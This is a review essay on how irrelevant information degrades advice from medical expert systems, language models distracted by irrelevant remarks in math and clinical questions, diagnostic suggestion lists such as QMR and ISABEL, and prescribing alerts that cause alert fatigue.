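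The case is hypothetical, but Miller and colleagues list findings accidentally omitted from disease profiles among the program's sources of error. Pople's *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* (1982) describes a slightly more cautious version of the rule. When the leading disease, A, has no competitors, the program first asks questions that could confirm it. The answers might count against A, but if the program runs out of useful questions, it still concludes that the patient has A.

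### Documented failures

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-I on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had 43 major diagnoses in total. The program made 25 of these diagnoses, counting those it ranked first without reaching a firm conclusion. The hospital's clinicians made 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in the journal made 35.

The program's most common error, which it made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case, it diagnosed a brain disorder caused by liver disease and attributed the patient's low potassium to that disorder. Low potassium can help bring on the disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. It dismissed a relevant finding as already explained, which is different from being misled by an irrelevant one. The test did not compare the same cases with and without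 irrelevant findings, so it can't show how many errors such findings caused.

Miller and colleagues report that redundant findings distort the scores. Patients with a high blood level of one form of bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, usually also have bilirubin in their urine. The program awards full points for both results, which makes it favour the most common explanation too strongly.

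Pople, one of the program's designers, reports that large amounts of minor data caused a similar problem. They could outweigh a few important and specific findings, which the program then disregarded. By the points table, one finding whose evoking strength and import are both 4 puts the disease that explains it 60 points ahead of one that does not. Seven minor findings, each with an evoking strength of 1 and an import of 2, put the disease that explains them 70 points ahead.

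In complex cases, Pople writes, the program "often begins its analysis by considering wholly inappropriate tasks" and may spend far too long on them. This rarely led to a false conclusion, because the program rescored all the diseases after each group of answers and often changed its focus. The main drawback was longer sessions. The designers also had to make the program slow to request tests, since it might otherwise have requested expensive ones to investigate a mistaken hypothesis. But its rules did not guarantee that it would find the right focus, and Pople acknowledges that it sometimes reached the wrong diagnosis as a result.

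Pople's critique is the most direct evidence that unimportant initial data can misdirect an expert system and occasionally change its conclusion. It relies on a designer's experience with hundreds of cases and an argument about how the rules work, not on an experiment. It also does not separate irrelevant findings from relevant but weak ones. No experiment seems to have run the same cases through an expert system with and without an irrelevant initial finding. Such a test would be simple, because a researcher could hold the patient's other findings and the answer to any given question constant.

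*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* describes a test of a diagnostic expert system on 36 patient cases. The researchers gave the system either all the clinical findings from each case or only those that physicians considered relevant. In comparisons with two language models, the system more often ranked the right diagnosis higher, with either set of findings. With all the findings but no laboratory results, its list included the right diagnosis in 20 of the 36 cases. The study varied which findings the system received but not when it received them, so it did not directly test the effect of irrelevant early data.

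The study also shows that filtering the input is hard. In a sample of the cases, three physicians independently picked out the relevant findings. Of the findings chosen by at least one physician, on average only 20% were chosen by all three, and half were chosen by only one. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), reordering the same evidence changed 29.0–52.9% of the final diagnostic outcomes of language models, which work differently from expert systems.

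### Misleading early clues and human experts

Human experts also save effort by considering only the diseases or faults that the first symptoms bring to mind. This works well unless a different problem produces similar symptoms. Johnson and Thompson (1981), in *Strolling Down the Garden Path*, examined tasks that lead experts into this error. To recover, an expert must notice that later evidence does not fit the first hypothesis and think of a better one.

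In *LCS*, Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues used cases of this kind to study both abilities. Four medical students, four trainees and four experts in children's heart disease diagnosed four cases while thinking aloud. Some cases began with strong signs of the wrong disease and later included critical evidence against it.

In one case, the patient's heart sounds were typical of a common defect, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. The sounds were good evidence of a heart defect, but they were equally consistent with the correct diagnosis, in which the veins from the lungs connect to the wrong place. It was reasonable to start with the common defect, but keeping that diagnosis after reading the findings that did not fit would have been a mistake.

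Feltovich and colleagues found consistent differences between the three levels of experience, and errors that recurred among the less experienced participants. They had predicted that novices would know mainly the textbook version of each disease, have vague expectations about its symptoms, and make few connections between similar diseases. Vague expectations make it harder to notice that a finding does not fit, and missing connections make it harder to think of an alternative. The experiment had only four people at each level, so it gives little idea of how large the differences are in general. The clues were also misleading rather than wholly irrelevant, so the results are better evidence of how people recover from a wrong hypothesis than of how often irrelevant facts lead to one.

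### When the user has to get the program back on track

A person working with an expert system could notice that it is pursuing the wrong hypothesis, but the usual division of labour makes this difficult. Woods's *Cognitive Technologies* describes a typical consultation in which the machine selects the data to collect, and the person supplies them and then accepts or rejects its solution. People already tend to fixate on their first assessment, and Woods was concerned that a machine's solution might make them consider even fewer alternatives.

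Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, observed technicians using an expert system to diagnose faults in electromechanical equipment. The technicians varied in experience, and the faults varied in difficulty. The system's designers had treated the technician mainly as someone who gathered data for the machine.

Technicians often had to do more than carry out the system's requests. Some problems were outside the system's competence, some of its instructions were too vague to follow without further knowledge, and sometimes the technician had to recover from an error. Getting a session back on track took substantial knowledge of the equipment and active participation in the diagnosis, so technicians who only carried out requests were poorly prepared to do it.

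Roth and colleagues studied how people and expert systems work together. They did not add irrelevant findings to test their effect, so the study can't show how often such findings misdirect a session. But a technician who enters an irrelevant or mistaken observation faces the same difficulty, because the system bases its next questions on that entry and may never prompt the technician to reconsider it.

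## How irrelevant context changes the advice of language models

A language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues. It gives advice by continuing the prompt, which is all the text it has received. Unlike an expert system, it has no fixed rules that determine which information can affect its advice, so an irrelevant remark anywhere in the prompt can affect it.

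### How a prompt becomes advice

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it processes the prompt and the answer so far in a series of layers. Within each layer, components called attention heads combine information from the earlier tokens. A head gives each of these tokens a score *s* and turns the scores into weights:

weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

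The attention weights add up to 1, and none is exactly zero. Training can make the weights of irrelevant tokens tiny, but nothing requires the model to identify irrelevant sentences and discard them in a separate step.

In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) describe a medical exam question whose correct answer was "smudge cells". When they added a sentence about the patient's aunt, whose parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers, the small model Llama-3.1-8B switched to "teardrop cells". When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it described the parrot as a red herring but still used it as a clue.

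Researchers measure the effect of irrelevant context by asking a model the same question with and without an irrelevant statement and comparing its accuracy. They know the right answer, and the added statement doesn't change it, so a fall in accuracy is evidence that the statement impaired the model.

### Mathematics and economics problems

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems, and the accuracy of the models of the time fell sharply. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, added clauses that seem relevant to the calculation but aren't, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. Several models did not regain their accuracy even when the prompt included eight worked solutions to the same question.

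In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) recreated the 2024 test and added two kinds of neutral clause of the same length for comparison, to separate the effect of irrelevance from that of length. The table shows the share of problems that two models solved when they could write out their reasoning.

| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
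|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Neutral, without numbers | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Neutral, with the same numbers as the misleading clause | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Irrelevant but apparently part of the calculation | 78.0% | 55.6% |

Length explains almost none of the loss. Stray numbers explain some of it, but most of it comes from clauses that look usable.

Qu and Gomes also traced where in Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers the clause causes errors. The model first reduces the story to an abstract problem, then plans the operations, fills in the numbers and calculates. For problems that the model got wrong because of the clause, Qu and Gomes replaced its internal representation of the question with the one from the neutral version. Up to layer 22, this fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36, when the model had planned its operations, the replacement had almost no effect. The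 clause therefore leads the model to plan the wrong operations, which it may then carry out correctly.

Models trained to reason at length make few mistakes on easy problems, but added sentences can still cause them to make more. The Decoder reports a test in which three additions to mathematics problems raised the error rate of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, from 1.5% to 4.5%. One addition stated that cats sleep for most of their lives. Another suggested a wrong number as the answer, which a model might reasonably treat as a hint from the user, so the figures don't isolate the effect of irrelevant facts.

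The broadest recent test, *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026), used harder problems. It gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. Each model answered every version five times. On average, the models solved 58.7% of the original problems, and adding the passage lowered this by 12.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and hardly changed for the other.

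More accurate models did not have smaller losses, which ranged from 2 to 23 points among the strongest models. Akimitsu did not include a neutral passage of the same length, but the arithmetic results suggest that length was not the main cause. The effect therefore persisted in leading models from the first half of 2026, at least on difficult problems. No published test seems to cover the strongest models of late 2026.

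### Irrelevant remarks in medical questions

In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant remarks to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each remark used a term from one of the wrong answers, either as a figure of speech or about someone other than the patient. In one question, a man found on the floor smelled of alcohol and slurred his speech. His aunt mentioned a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o diagnosed the man with low blood sugar and cited the candy as support.

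Accuracy fell by between 1.3% and 17.9%, depending on the model and the type of remark. The average drop was just under 4% for commercial models and almost 11% for general-purpose models that anyone can download. Training on medical texts made no significant difference overall. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025) describes a similar test on 2,904 neurosurgery questions, in which irrelevant clinical language lowered the accuracy of all 28 models, by up to 20.4%.

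The system can also introduce distracting information. Many medical systems search a library for passages related to the question and insert them into the prompt. When Vishwanath and colleagues did this with a standard medical textbook, accuracy changed by anywhere from a 10.3% loss to a 1.9% gain. Designers therefore can't assume that adding material from a good source will improve the advice.

Hong and colleagues looked for more damaging remarks. For each question, another model wrote eight candidate remarks for every wrong answer, and the researchers kept the one that pulled that model furthest from the right answer. Two doctoral students in epidemiology checked 100 of the questions and found none in which the remark changed the correct answer. The remarks lowered the accuracy of nine downloadable models by 19 to 32 percentage points, while the remarks used by Vishwanath and colleagues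 lowered the same models' accuracy by 7 to 13 points.

The larger losses came from remarks selected to mislead the model, so they don't show the effect of an average one. Small talk in a real consultation isn't selected this way, but a long transcript may contain dozens of irrelevant remarks, whereas these questions contained one. It is also unclear how much irrelevant remarks worsen current commercial models' answers to medical questions. The best results come from 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were among the least affected, and the nine models in the 2026 test were all much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

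### Whether reasoning protects a model

Akimitsu concluded that reasoning does not protect models from irrelevant context. Accuracy fell 11.4 points (from 66.5% to 55.1%) in models that reason by default and 13.9 points (from 44.3% to 30.4%) in models with no reasoning mode, and the difference between these drops was not significant. Relative to their original accuracy, however, the first group lost 17% and the second 31%. Neither comparison settles whether reasoning helps, because the second group had only five models, and they differed from the others in more than reasoning.

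A better comparison uses the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Hong and colleagues found that the remarks of Vishwanath and colleagues lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 13.1 points without reasoning and 7.5 points with it. Reasoning seems to have reduced the loss for this model.

Further reasoning can also make a model's answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) uses problems that begin like the famous paradox about shared birthdays in a room but end by asking how many rooms there are. Models sometimes considered a simple answer partway through their reasoning, then returned to the distracting details. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), distractors that more closely resembled the question led to longer reasoning and lower accuracy. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so the models were probably mistaking similar material for useful evidence.

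### The wording of patients' messages

The way a patient writes can also be irrelevant information. Typing errors, extra spaces and colourful language can make a model's treatment recommendations less accurate, according to MIT News's summary of *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025). *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) finds that changes of gender and style affected models' treatment recommendations more than people's.

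*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten physicians with five models. Both groups read descriptions of patients and decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. Some versions of the descriptions changed or removed the patient's gender, and others used more colourful or more hesitant language. The researchers took the majority view of three physicians on the original wording as the right answer.

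GPT-4o agreed with this standard in 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.1 points and lowered the score of another model, Qwen2.5-32B, by 15.9. The models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewording often made them recommend it even more. A service that used these models might therefore send more people to a clinic because of how they write.

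The rewording may have changed medically relevant information, since a patient's hesitation can itself be a clue. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged over the four kinds of rewording, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while physicians gained 0.8. This comparison is biased in the physicians' favor because it excludes cases where their majority decision changed. The models' losses are still hard to explain by a change in the patients' needs. All five models are now old, and current ones may react differently.

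### Wrong turns in long conversations

In a conversation, the prompt for each new answer usually includes the model's earlier answers. If the model guessed wrongly about something the user had not yet explained, that guess stays in the prompt after the user supplies the facts. The guess is then irrelevant to the task, but it can still influence the next answer.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) reports simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Each model received the full instructions either at once or in pieces over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models tended to make assumptions early, propose a complete solution too soon and then rely on it too much. This resembles the behavior of the expert systems that pursued a wrong first hypothesis. However, the simulation changed both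 how the instructions arrived and what the prompt contained, so the 39% figure does not measure the effect of the wrong guesses alone.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes models' poorer performance in such conversations to a gap between what users mean and what models infer, not to a lack of ability. It reports a method that substantially reduces the drop in performance. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews evidence that models struggle to correct themselves unaided but often can when someone tells them where the error is. It also cites work in which removing all of a model's earlier answers sometimes didn't harm the conversation. A user who notices that a conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new one with all the facts in one message. These findings suggest the problem persisted into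 2026, but they don't establish how large it is in the newest models.

### Wrong, padded and unstable advice

Wrong recommendations are the harm these tests measure best. Most of the tests score only the final answer, so they count a response as a success even if it pads the right recommendation with irrelevant material, such as a paragraph on why the parrot doesn't matter. The user still has to read that material, and it may dilute the relevant evidence.

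There is some evidence that people decide better when a system leaves out the less useful parts of a language model's analysis. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used such analyses to predict incomes and repeat offending. Their predictions were more accurate when an algorithm selected the most informative analyses than when the analyses appeared in sequence or in ranked order. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to the selection rather than to the smaller amount of text. They did not add irrelevant input to the prompts, so the experiment does not measure how much unnecessary text a distracting prompt adds to a model's advice.

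Advice can also vary with details that should not matter, even when average accuracy barely moves:

fall in accuracy = share of answers that go from right to wrong − share that go from wrong to right

Suppose a language model gives advice on 100 patients, and rewording their cases turns 10 right answers into wrong ones and 7 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls by only 3 points, but at least 17 patients get different advice. The number could be higher, since some wrong answers may change to other wrong answers. A hospital that looks only at average accuracy will miss most of this variation. It could measure the variation by running the same cases in several wordings and counting how often the advice changes.

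Asking the same question again is a weaker check. In Akimitsu's experiment, the irrelevant passage made models that reason by default slightly less consistent over the five repetitions. Models without a reasoning mode became slightly more consistent but less accurate, so they sometimes repeated the same wrong answer.

### Filtering the input and its cost

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant information. In 2023, Shi and colleagues found that this helped, but it had no significant effect in the medical tests of Vishwanath and colleagues. Kemmelmeier had given people a similar instruction, which did not work either.

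Hong and colleagues compared several remedies on three small models. One had the model rewrite the case without irrelevant material before answering. Another had it identify the irrelevant facts and then reason about the case. Their own method, EXCISE, blocks one sentence by setting the model's attention weights for it to zero. The table gives the range of accuracy changes across the three models, in percentage points.

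| Remedy | Questions with a distracting remark | Same questions without it | Another medical exam, no added remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore irrelevant text | −0.5 to −0.2 | +0.2 to +0.6 | −0.7 to 0.0 |
| Rewriting the case first | +2.8 to +15.0 | −0.6 to +0.9 | −0.4 to +1.1 |
| Identifying irrelevant facts, then reasoning | −5.5 to −0.7 | −8.0 to −0.7 | −1.1 to −0.7 |
| Blocking one sentence (EXCISE) | +16.7 to +22.8 | −2.1 to −1.5 | −4.0 to +0.4 |

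EXCISE first finds the sentence whose removal would most weaken the model's current answer. In an ordinary case, this is often a key symptom, and removing it every time would be seriously harmful, so the method blocks the sentence only if the model's internal representation of it fits poorly with the rest of the case. When an irrelevant remark had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the remark was the worst-fitting sentence 78–93% of the time. The models thus contained information that could identify the distraction, but they did not use it in their answers.

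Whether filtering is worthwhile depends on how often prompts contain a distraction. If a share *p* of them do, the overall change in accuracy is

*p* × gain − (1 − *p*) × cost

This is positive when *p*, the share of prompts that contain a distraction, is greater than loss / (gain + loss). For Llama-3.1-8B, EXCISE gained 16.7 points and lost 2.1, so it helps overall if more than 11% of prompts contain a distraction. With the milder remarks of Vishwanath and colleagues it gained only 5.0 points, and on the other exam it lost 4.0. The threshold would then be 44%, though the two figures come from different sets of questions.

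The calculation treats all errors as equally serious. Removing a patient's allergy from the prompt could do far more harm than leaving in a remark about a parrot. Exam questions are also a poor test of this risk, because their writers have already chosen most of the facts. In real records, a detail that fits poorly with the rest of the case may be a sign of a second disease.

A remedy can also appear to work for the wrong reason. Hong and colleagues switched off attention heads that earlier work had linked to distraction, and accuracy on questions with a distracting sentence added rose from 40.8% to 58.8%. But when the added sentence pointed to the right answer, the same change lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 32.9%. The models were still using the sentence, but now they avoided the answer it pointed to.

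Blocking a sentence requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial systems don't have. They can still have a model rewrite the case first, though in this test rewriting took three to four seconds per question instead of about 0.04. Developers can also change how they train the model. In *Lost in the Noise*, a reward that reduced distracted reasoning produced more accurate models than a reward for right answers alone.

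### From the model's error to the user's decision

No experiment seems to have added an irrelevant detail to a prompt, recorded how it changed the model's advice, and then measured what a person decided with that advice. Sari and Noviyanti's experiment with ChatGPT measured the auditors' ratings but not whether the irrelevant facts had changed ChatGPT's own ratings. Gourabathina and colleagues leave the influence of models on clinicians for future work. The effect on human decisions is therefore an inference from studies showing that irrelevant context makes advice worse and separate studies showing that people follow bad advice.

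*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often people answered difficult questions correctly with a model's help. When the model gave no explanation or sources, people were right 67.2% of the time if its answer was right and 21.8% of the time if its answer was wrong, a difference of 45.4 points. If the same difference applied to Akimitsu's problems, the 12.3-point loss in the models' accuracy would lower users' accuracy by about 5.6 points (0.123 × 45.4).

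This is a rough guide at best, because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people could answer alone, and participants found the wrong answers especially plausible. Experts would probably resist more of the errors, particularly if the answer openly relied on an irrelevant detail such as a parrot. But users have often read the same irrelevant remark that was in the model's input, and it may have pushed them toward the same mistake.

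Advice made worse by irrelevant context may still be better than no advice. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read a model's analysis, and the rate of harmful effects was 6.6% for the worst model. The study did not test irrelevant context.

The form of an answer does little to help users catch these errors. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the irrelevant passage lowered the share with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the final answer still followed from the stated reasoning about as often as before (84.6% compared with 85.9%). The passage also reduced accuracy more on problems that the models had rated as easy, which a busy user might not check. This is partly because the models could rarely solve the hardest problems even without the passage, so their accuracy on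 those problems had less room to fall.

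## Long diagnosis lists, inapplicable alerts and explanations that explain nothing

A decision support system can mix useful output with output that is irrelevant to the case. A diagnostic program may list the patient's disease along with twenty others, and a prescribing system may show one serious warning among dozens that don't apply. The user then has to pick out what is relevant. Doctors often manage this with lists of diagnoses, although the least experienced adopt more of the irrelevant entries. Alerts cause more trouble, because users who see many irrelevant ones tend to dismiss the relevant ones too.

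### Ranked lists from QMR and ILIAD

QMR (Quick Medical Reference, a successor to INTERNIST-I) and ILIAD were diagnostic programs that doctors could consult in the 1990s. The doctor entered the patient's symptoms, signs and test results, and the program listed possible diseases with the most likely at the top. ILIAD gave each disease a probability, while QMR ranked diseases using ratings similar to INTERNIST-I's.

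Programs of this kind offered 20 to 30 possible diagnoses (Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues, 2006, *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*). If the patient has only one disease, at least 19 entries in a list of 20 are wrong. A wrong entry can still be useful, since a doctor may need to rule out a dangerous disease that the patient turns out not to have.

In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) tested both programs with 216 people at three academic medical centres. A third were senior physicians, a third residents (doctors in specialist training) and a third final-year medical students. Each diagnosed nine difficult cases, first alone and then with one of the programs, and listed up to six diagnoses each time. Their lists included the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before they consulted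 the program and in 45.4% afterwards.

This net gain is the difference between the 232 cases in which participants added the correct diagnosis and the 117 in which they dropped it. They found about 20% of the correct diagnoses they had missed and lost 15% of those they already had.

Irrelevant entries may have displaced some of the lost diagnoses, because a participant who had already listed six could add a suggestion only by removing one. But participants may also have misread good output, or changed their minds on their own while spending about 22 minutes reconsidering each case. Friedman and colleagues had no group that reconsidered the cases without a program, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

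Students gained most. Kostopoulou and colleagues report that, excluding students, accuracy was 46.4% before and 50.8% after, which implies that the students' accuracy rose from about 26% to about 35%. The students had more room to improve because they started with fewer correct diagnoses. The published figures do not show whether they also abandoned more of their initially correct diagnoses than the other participants did.

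Elstein and colleagues had earlier run a pilot of ILIAD with 16 participants (*Effects of a Decision-Support System on the Diagnostic-Accuracy of Users*, 1996). One aim was to find out how incomplete patient data affect the program's output. This matters in practice because a program given fewer findings has less evidence for ruling out diseases. The participants had different levels of training, and there were too few of them to show who is likely to abandon a correct diagnosis.

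In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs, 1999), 108 physicians used QMR to diagnose written cases, which the researchers had sorted by difficulty and by how good QMR's information was likely to be. Physicians did better on the cases where QMR could give better information, and they were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it. The researchers concluded that physicians can use helpful suggestions even when irrelevant ones appear beside them. However, nobody diagnosed the cases without QMR, so the irrelevant entries could have led physicians to miss some correct diagnoses without the researchers detecting it.

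Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (2003), in *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed*, later studied where the correct diagnosis appeared on the screen. They had 70 residents diagnose four difficult cases each, first alone and then with QMR, and analysed the last screen each resident saved. The residents held strongly to their first diagnoses, but the changes they did make were related to whether the correct diagnosis was among QMR's top ten.

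Residents who already suspected the correct diagnosis were more likely to get QMR to display it prominently, perhaps because they entered the findings that supported it. The results therefore don't establish that wrong diagnoses higher on the list cause residents to overlook a correct one in fifteenth place. To measure the effect of position alone, a researcher would have to place the correct diagnosis high or low at random.

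### Adding suggestions or swapping them

Ramnarayan and colleagues counted the irrelevant diagnoses directly. They tested ISABEL, a program that displays ten unranked suggestions for a sick child, and its maker was part of the team. Seventy-six paediatricians and medical students recorded their diagnoses, tests and treatments for simulated cases, then saw the suggestions and could revise their plans. They could not reread the case, which limited the effect of thinking about it again. The table gives the average number of diagnoses per case before and after the suggestions, for the 52 participants who completed all twelve of their cases.

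| Participants | All diagnoses | Irrelevant diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 3.3 → 4.6 | 0.4 → 0.7 |
| Registrars | 4.3 → 5.9 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Senior house officers | 4.4 → 6.1 | 0.6 → 1.4 |
| Medical students | 4.0 → 6.6 | 1.1 → 2.2 |

About a quarter of the diagnoses that consultants added were irrelevant, compared with about two-fifths of those that students added. But no participant dropped an important diagnosis. The most likely diagnosis was on participants' lists in 67.5% of cases before they consulted ISABEL and 74.7% afterwards, and ISABEL had suggested every important diagnosis that they added. The irrelevant diagnoses led to only about one extra irrelevant test for every eleven cases.

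Some displacement did occur in the choice of tests. After seeing the suggestions, participants added 86 important tests but deleted 64 that they had already planned. Ramnarayan and colleagues don't report why, so it isn't clear that irrelevant suggestions caused the deletions. A study that measured only diagnoses would have missed them.

ISABEL's users probably kept their correct diagnoses partly because they could list as many as they liked. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) report a stricter test in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*. Twenty-two physicians had two minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses, and half of them saw an AI's list of ten suggestions. The list contained the correct diagnosis in eight of the sixteen cases.

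Among physicians who saw the list, 70.2% of diagnoses matched an entry on it, compared with 55.1% among those who did not. In the eight cases where every suggestion was wrong, 56% of diagnoses from physicians who saw the list matched it, again about 15 percentage points more than from those who did not. There were only three places, so each of these wrong diagnoses took one that the correct diagnosis might have filled. The statistical tests treated the 975 diagnoses as independent although they came from only 22 people, so the 15-point difference is less certain than the published interval of 8.9 to 21.4 percentage points suggests.

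Interns followed the list most. Most said they looked at it soon after reading the case, while most of the more senior physicians formed their own diagnoses first. The list did not significantly affect the diagnoses of attending physicians, the most senior group. Overall accuracy was no different with the list than without it, according to *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, which reports the main results of the same trial. The benefit of the good lists and the harm of the bad ones may have cancelled out.

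A list can also make doctors consider fewer diseases. In *Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors*, 26 clinicians each diagnosed eight cases with a program designed for rheumatic diseases in children. With only textbooks, articles and web searches, they had left both the correct diagnosis and its general category off their lists 28% of the time. With the program, this fell to 15%. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones, and the clinicians' lists became shorter. This may be partly because a program for one specialty has fewer unrelated diseases to suggest.

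These were all simulated cases. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a later version of ISABEL on 1,204 patients in four Swiss emergency departments, which alternated between periods with and without the program. The researchers counted a diagnosis as possibly poor if, for example, it changed within two weeks or the patient needed unscheduled care. In both groups, 18% of patients had a possibly poor diagnosis (odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30).

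The program's suggestions seem to have made little difference, good or bad, and they did not lengthen the physicians' own lists of diagnoses. About 79% of patients in the supported group left with a single diagnosis, compared with 78% in the other group, and the use of scans and laboratory tests was similar. More patients in the supported group needed unscheduled care within seven days (10% compared with 7%), but this was one of many comparisons and the difference was no longer significant at fourteen days.

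Hautz and colleagues point out that a written case presents all the relevant information at once, so doctors can only make errors of reasoning. In an emergency department, doctors may never collect the crucial finding, and a program can't use a finding that nobody enters. The residents in the trial also discussed every patient with a consultant, who could have suggested diagnoses they had missed without the program's help.

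### Alerts that don't apply to the patient

Unlike a diagnosis list, which a doctor chooses to consult, an alert may interrupt the doctor's work uninvited. Prescribing systems display alerts when, for instance, two drugs interact or the patient has a recorded allergy. They can prevent many errors. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites reductions in medication errors of up to 81% among hospital patients. But a warning can be medically sound and still be irrelevant to the patient.

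Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, assessed whether alerts at a German university hospital had appropriate content and, separately, whether they were relevant to the patient. The system displayed 1,799 alerts for 160 patients. Pharmacists checked the 647 that the system classed as severe or that concerned duplicate prescriptions. They rated the content of 535 as appropriate but found only 105, or 16% of those checked, relevant to the patient. The hospital had already switched off 12 of the system's 19 kinds of check.

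One alert warned that candesartan (for high blood pressure) and spironolactone (a diuretic) can together raise a patient's potassium. The pharmacists counted it as irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. But potassium can rise later, so some of the alerts they rejected may have deserved attention.

The system's severity ratings were a poor guide to which alerts pharmacists found relevant. The system never classed a duplicate prescription as severe, yet alerts about duplicates were among those pharmacists most often found relevant. Pharmacists found none of the allergy alerts relevant.

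Other alerts reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that was meant to prompt hospital staff to check a patient's medication at admission but also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

### How irrelevant alerts weaken relevant ones

Suppose a system displays 20 alerts a week and 10 of them are relevant. A doctor has good reason to read each one. If the hospital adds 180 irrelevant alerts that look the same, only 5% are relevant, and a busy doctor may reasonably decide that reading them all is not worth the time. The doctor then dismisses the 10 relevant alerts with the rest, although they are as informative as before. Designers often create this problem by trying to catch every problem a patient might have, because a more sensitive alert usually also goes off more often when nothing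 is wrong.

Doctors override most alerts about drug interactions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% in different healthcare systems, with a median of 87%. A high rate doesn't by itself show harm, since doctors should override irrelevant alerts. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that doctors in intensive care override about 90% of interaction alerts, and that about 84% of these overrides seem appropriate.

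Those two figures imply that doctors override most relevant alerts. Out of 100 alerts, doctors override 90, about 14 of them wrongly, and accept 10. If all 10 accepted alerts were relevant, doctors would have overridden 14 of the 24 relevant alerts, or nearly 60%. The share would be higher if some of the accepted alerts were irrelevant. This estimate is rough because the two percentages may come from different hospitals.

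It is harder to show that the irrelevant alerts cause doctors to miss the relevant ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. But the study compared different nurses at one point in time and relied partly on their own reports. Nurses on busy wards may have received more alerts and had less time to read each one.

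Repetition is another likely cause. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined hospital alerts that warned doctors when a patient's genes affected how the body handles certain painkillers. Each additional alert was more likely to be overridden. Many alerts concerned drugs that the patient had already taken without trouble, and doctors accepted alerts more often when more than 409 days had passed since the last prescription. A repeated warning is redundant for a doctor who has already considered the risk and decided to continue.

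An alert's effect also depends on how much it requires of the user. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2%, and reminders 0.99%. Reminders made up 42% of the alerts, so many of the hospital's messages had almost no effect. Mandatory alerts presumably leave prescribers little choice, so the 96.9% doesn't show that prescribers read them more carefully.

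### Removing irrelevant alerts

*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* summarizes the best evidence that hospitals should show fewer alerts, a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched, in random order, to a system that warned only about high-risk combinations of drugs. The change led staff to administer 12% fewer of these combinations (95% confidence interval 5 to 18%) among 9,887 patients. Patients also had shorter stays, and staff appropriately monitored more of the high-risk combinations they used.

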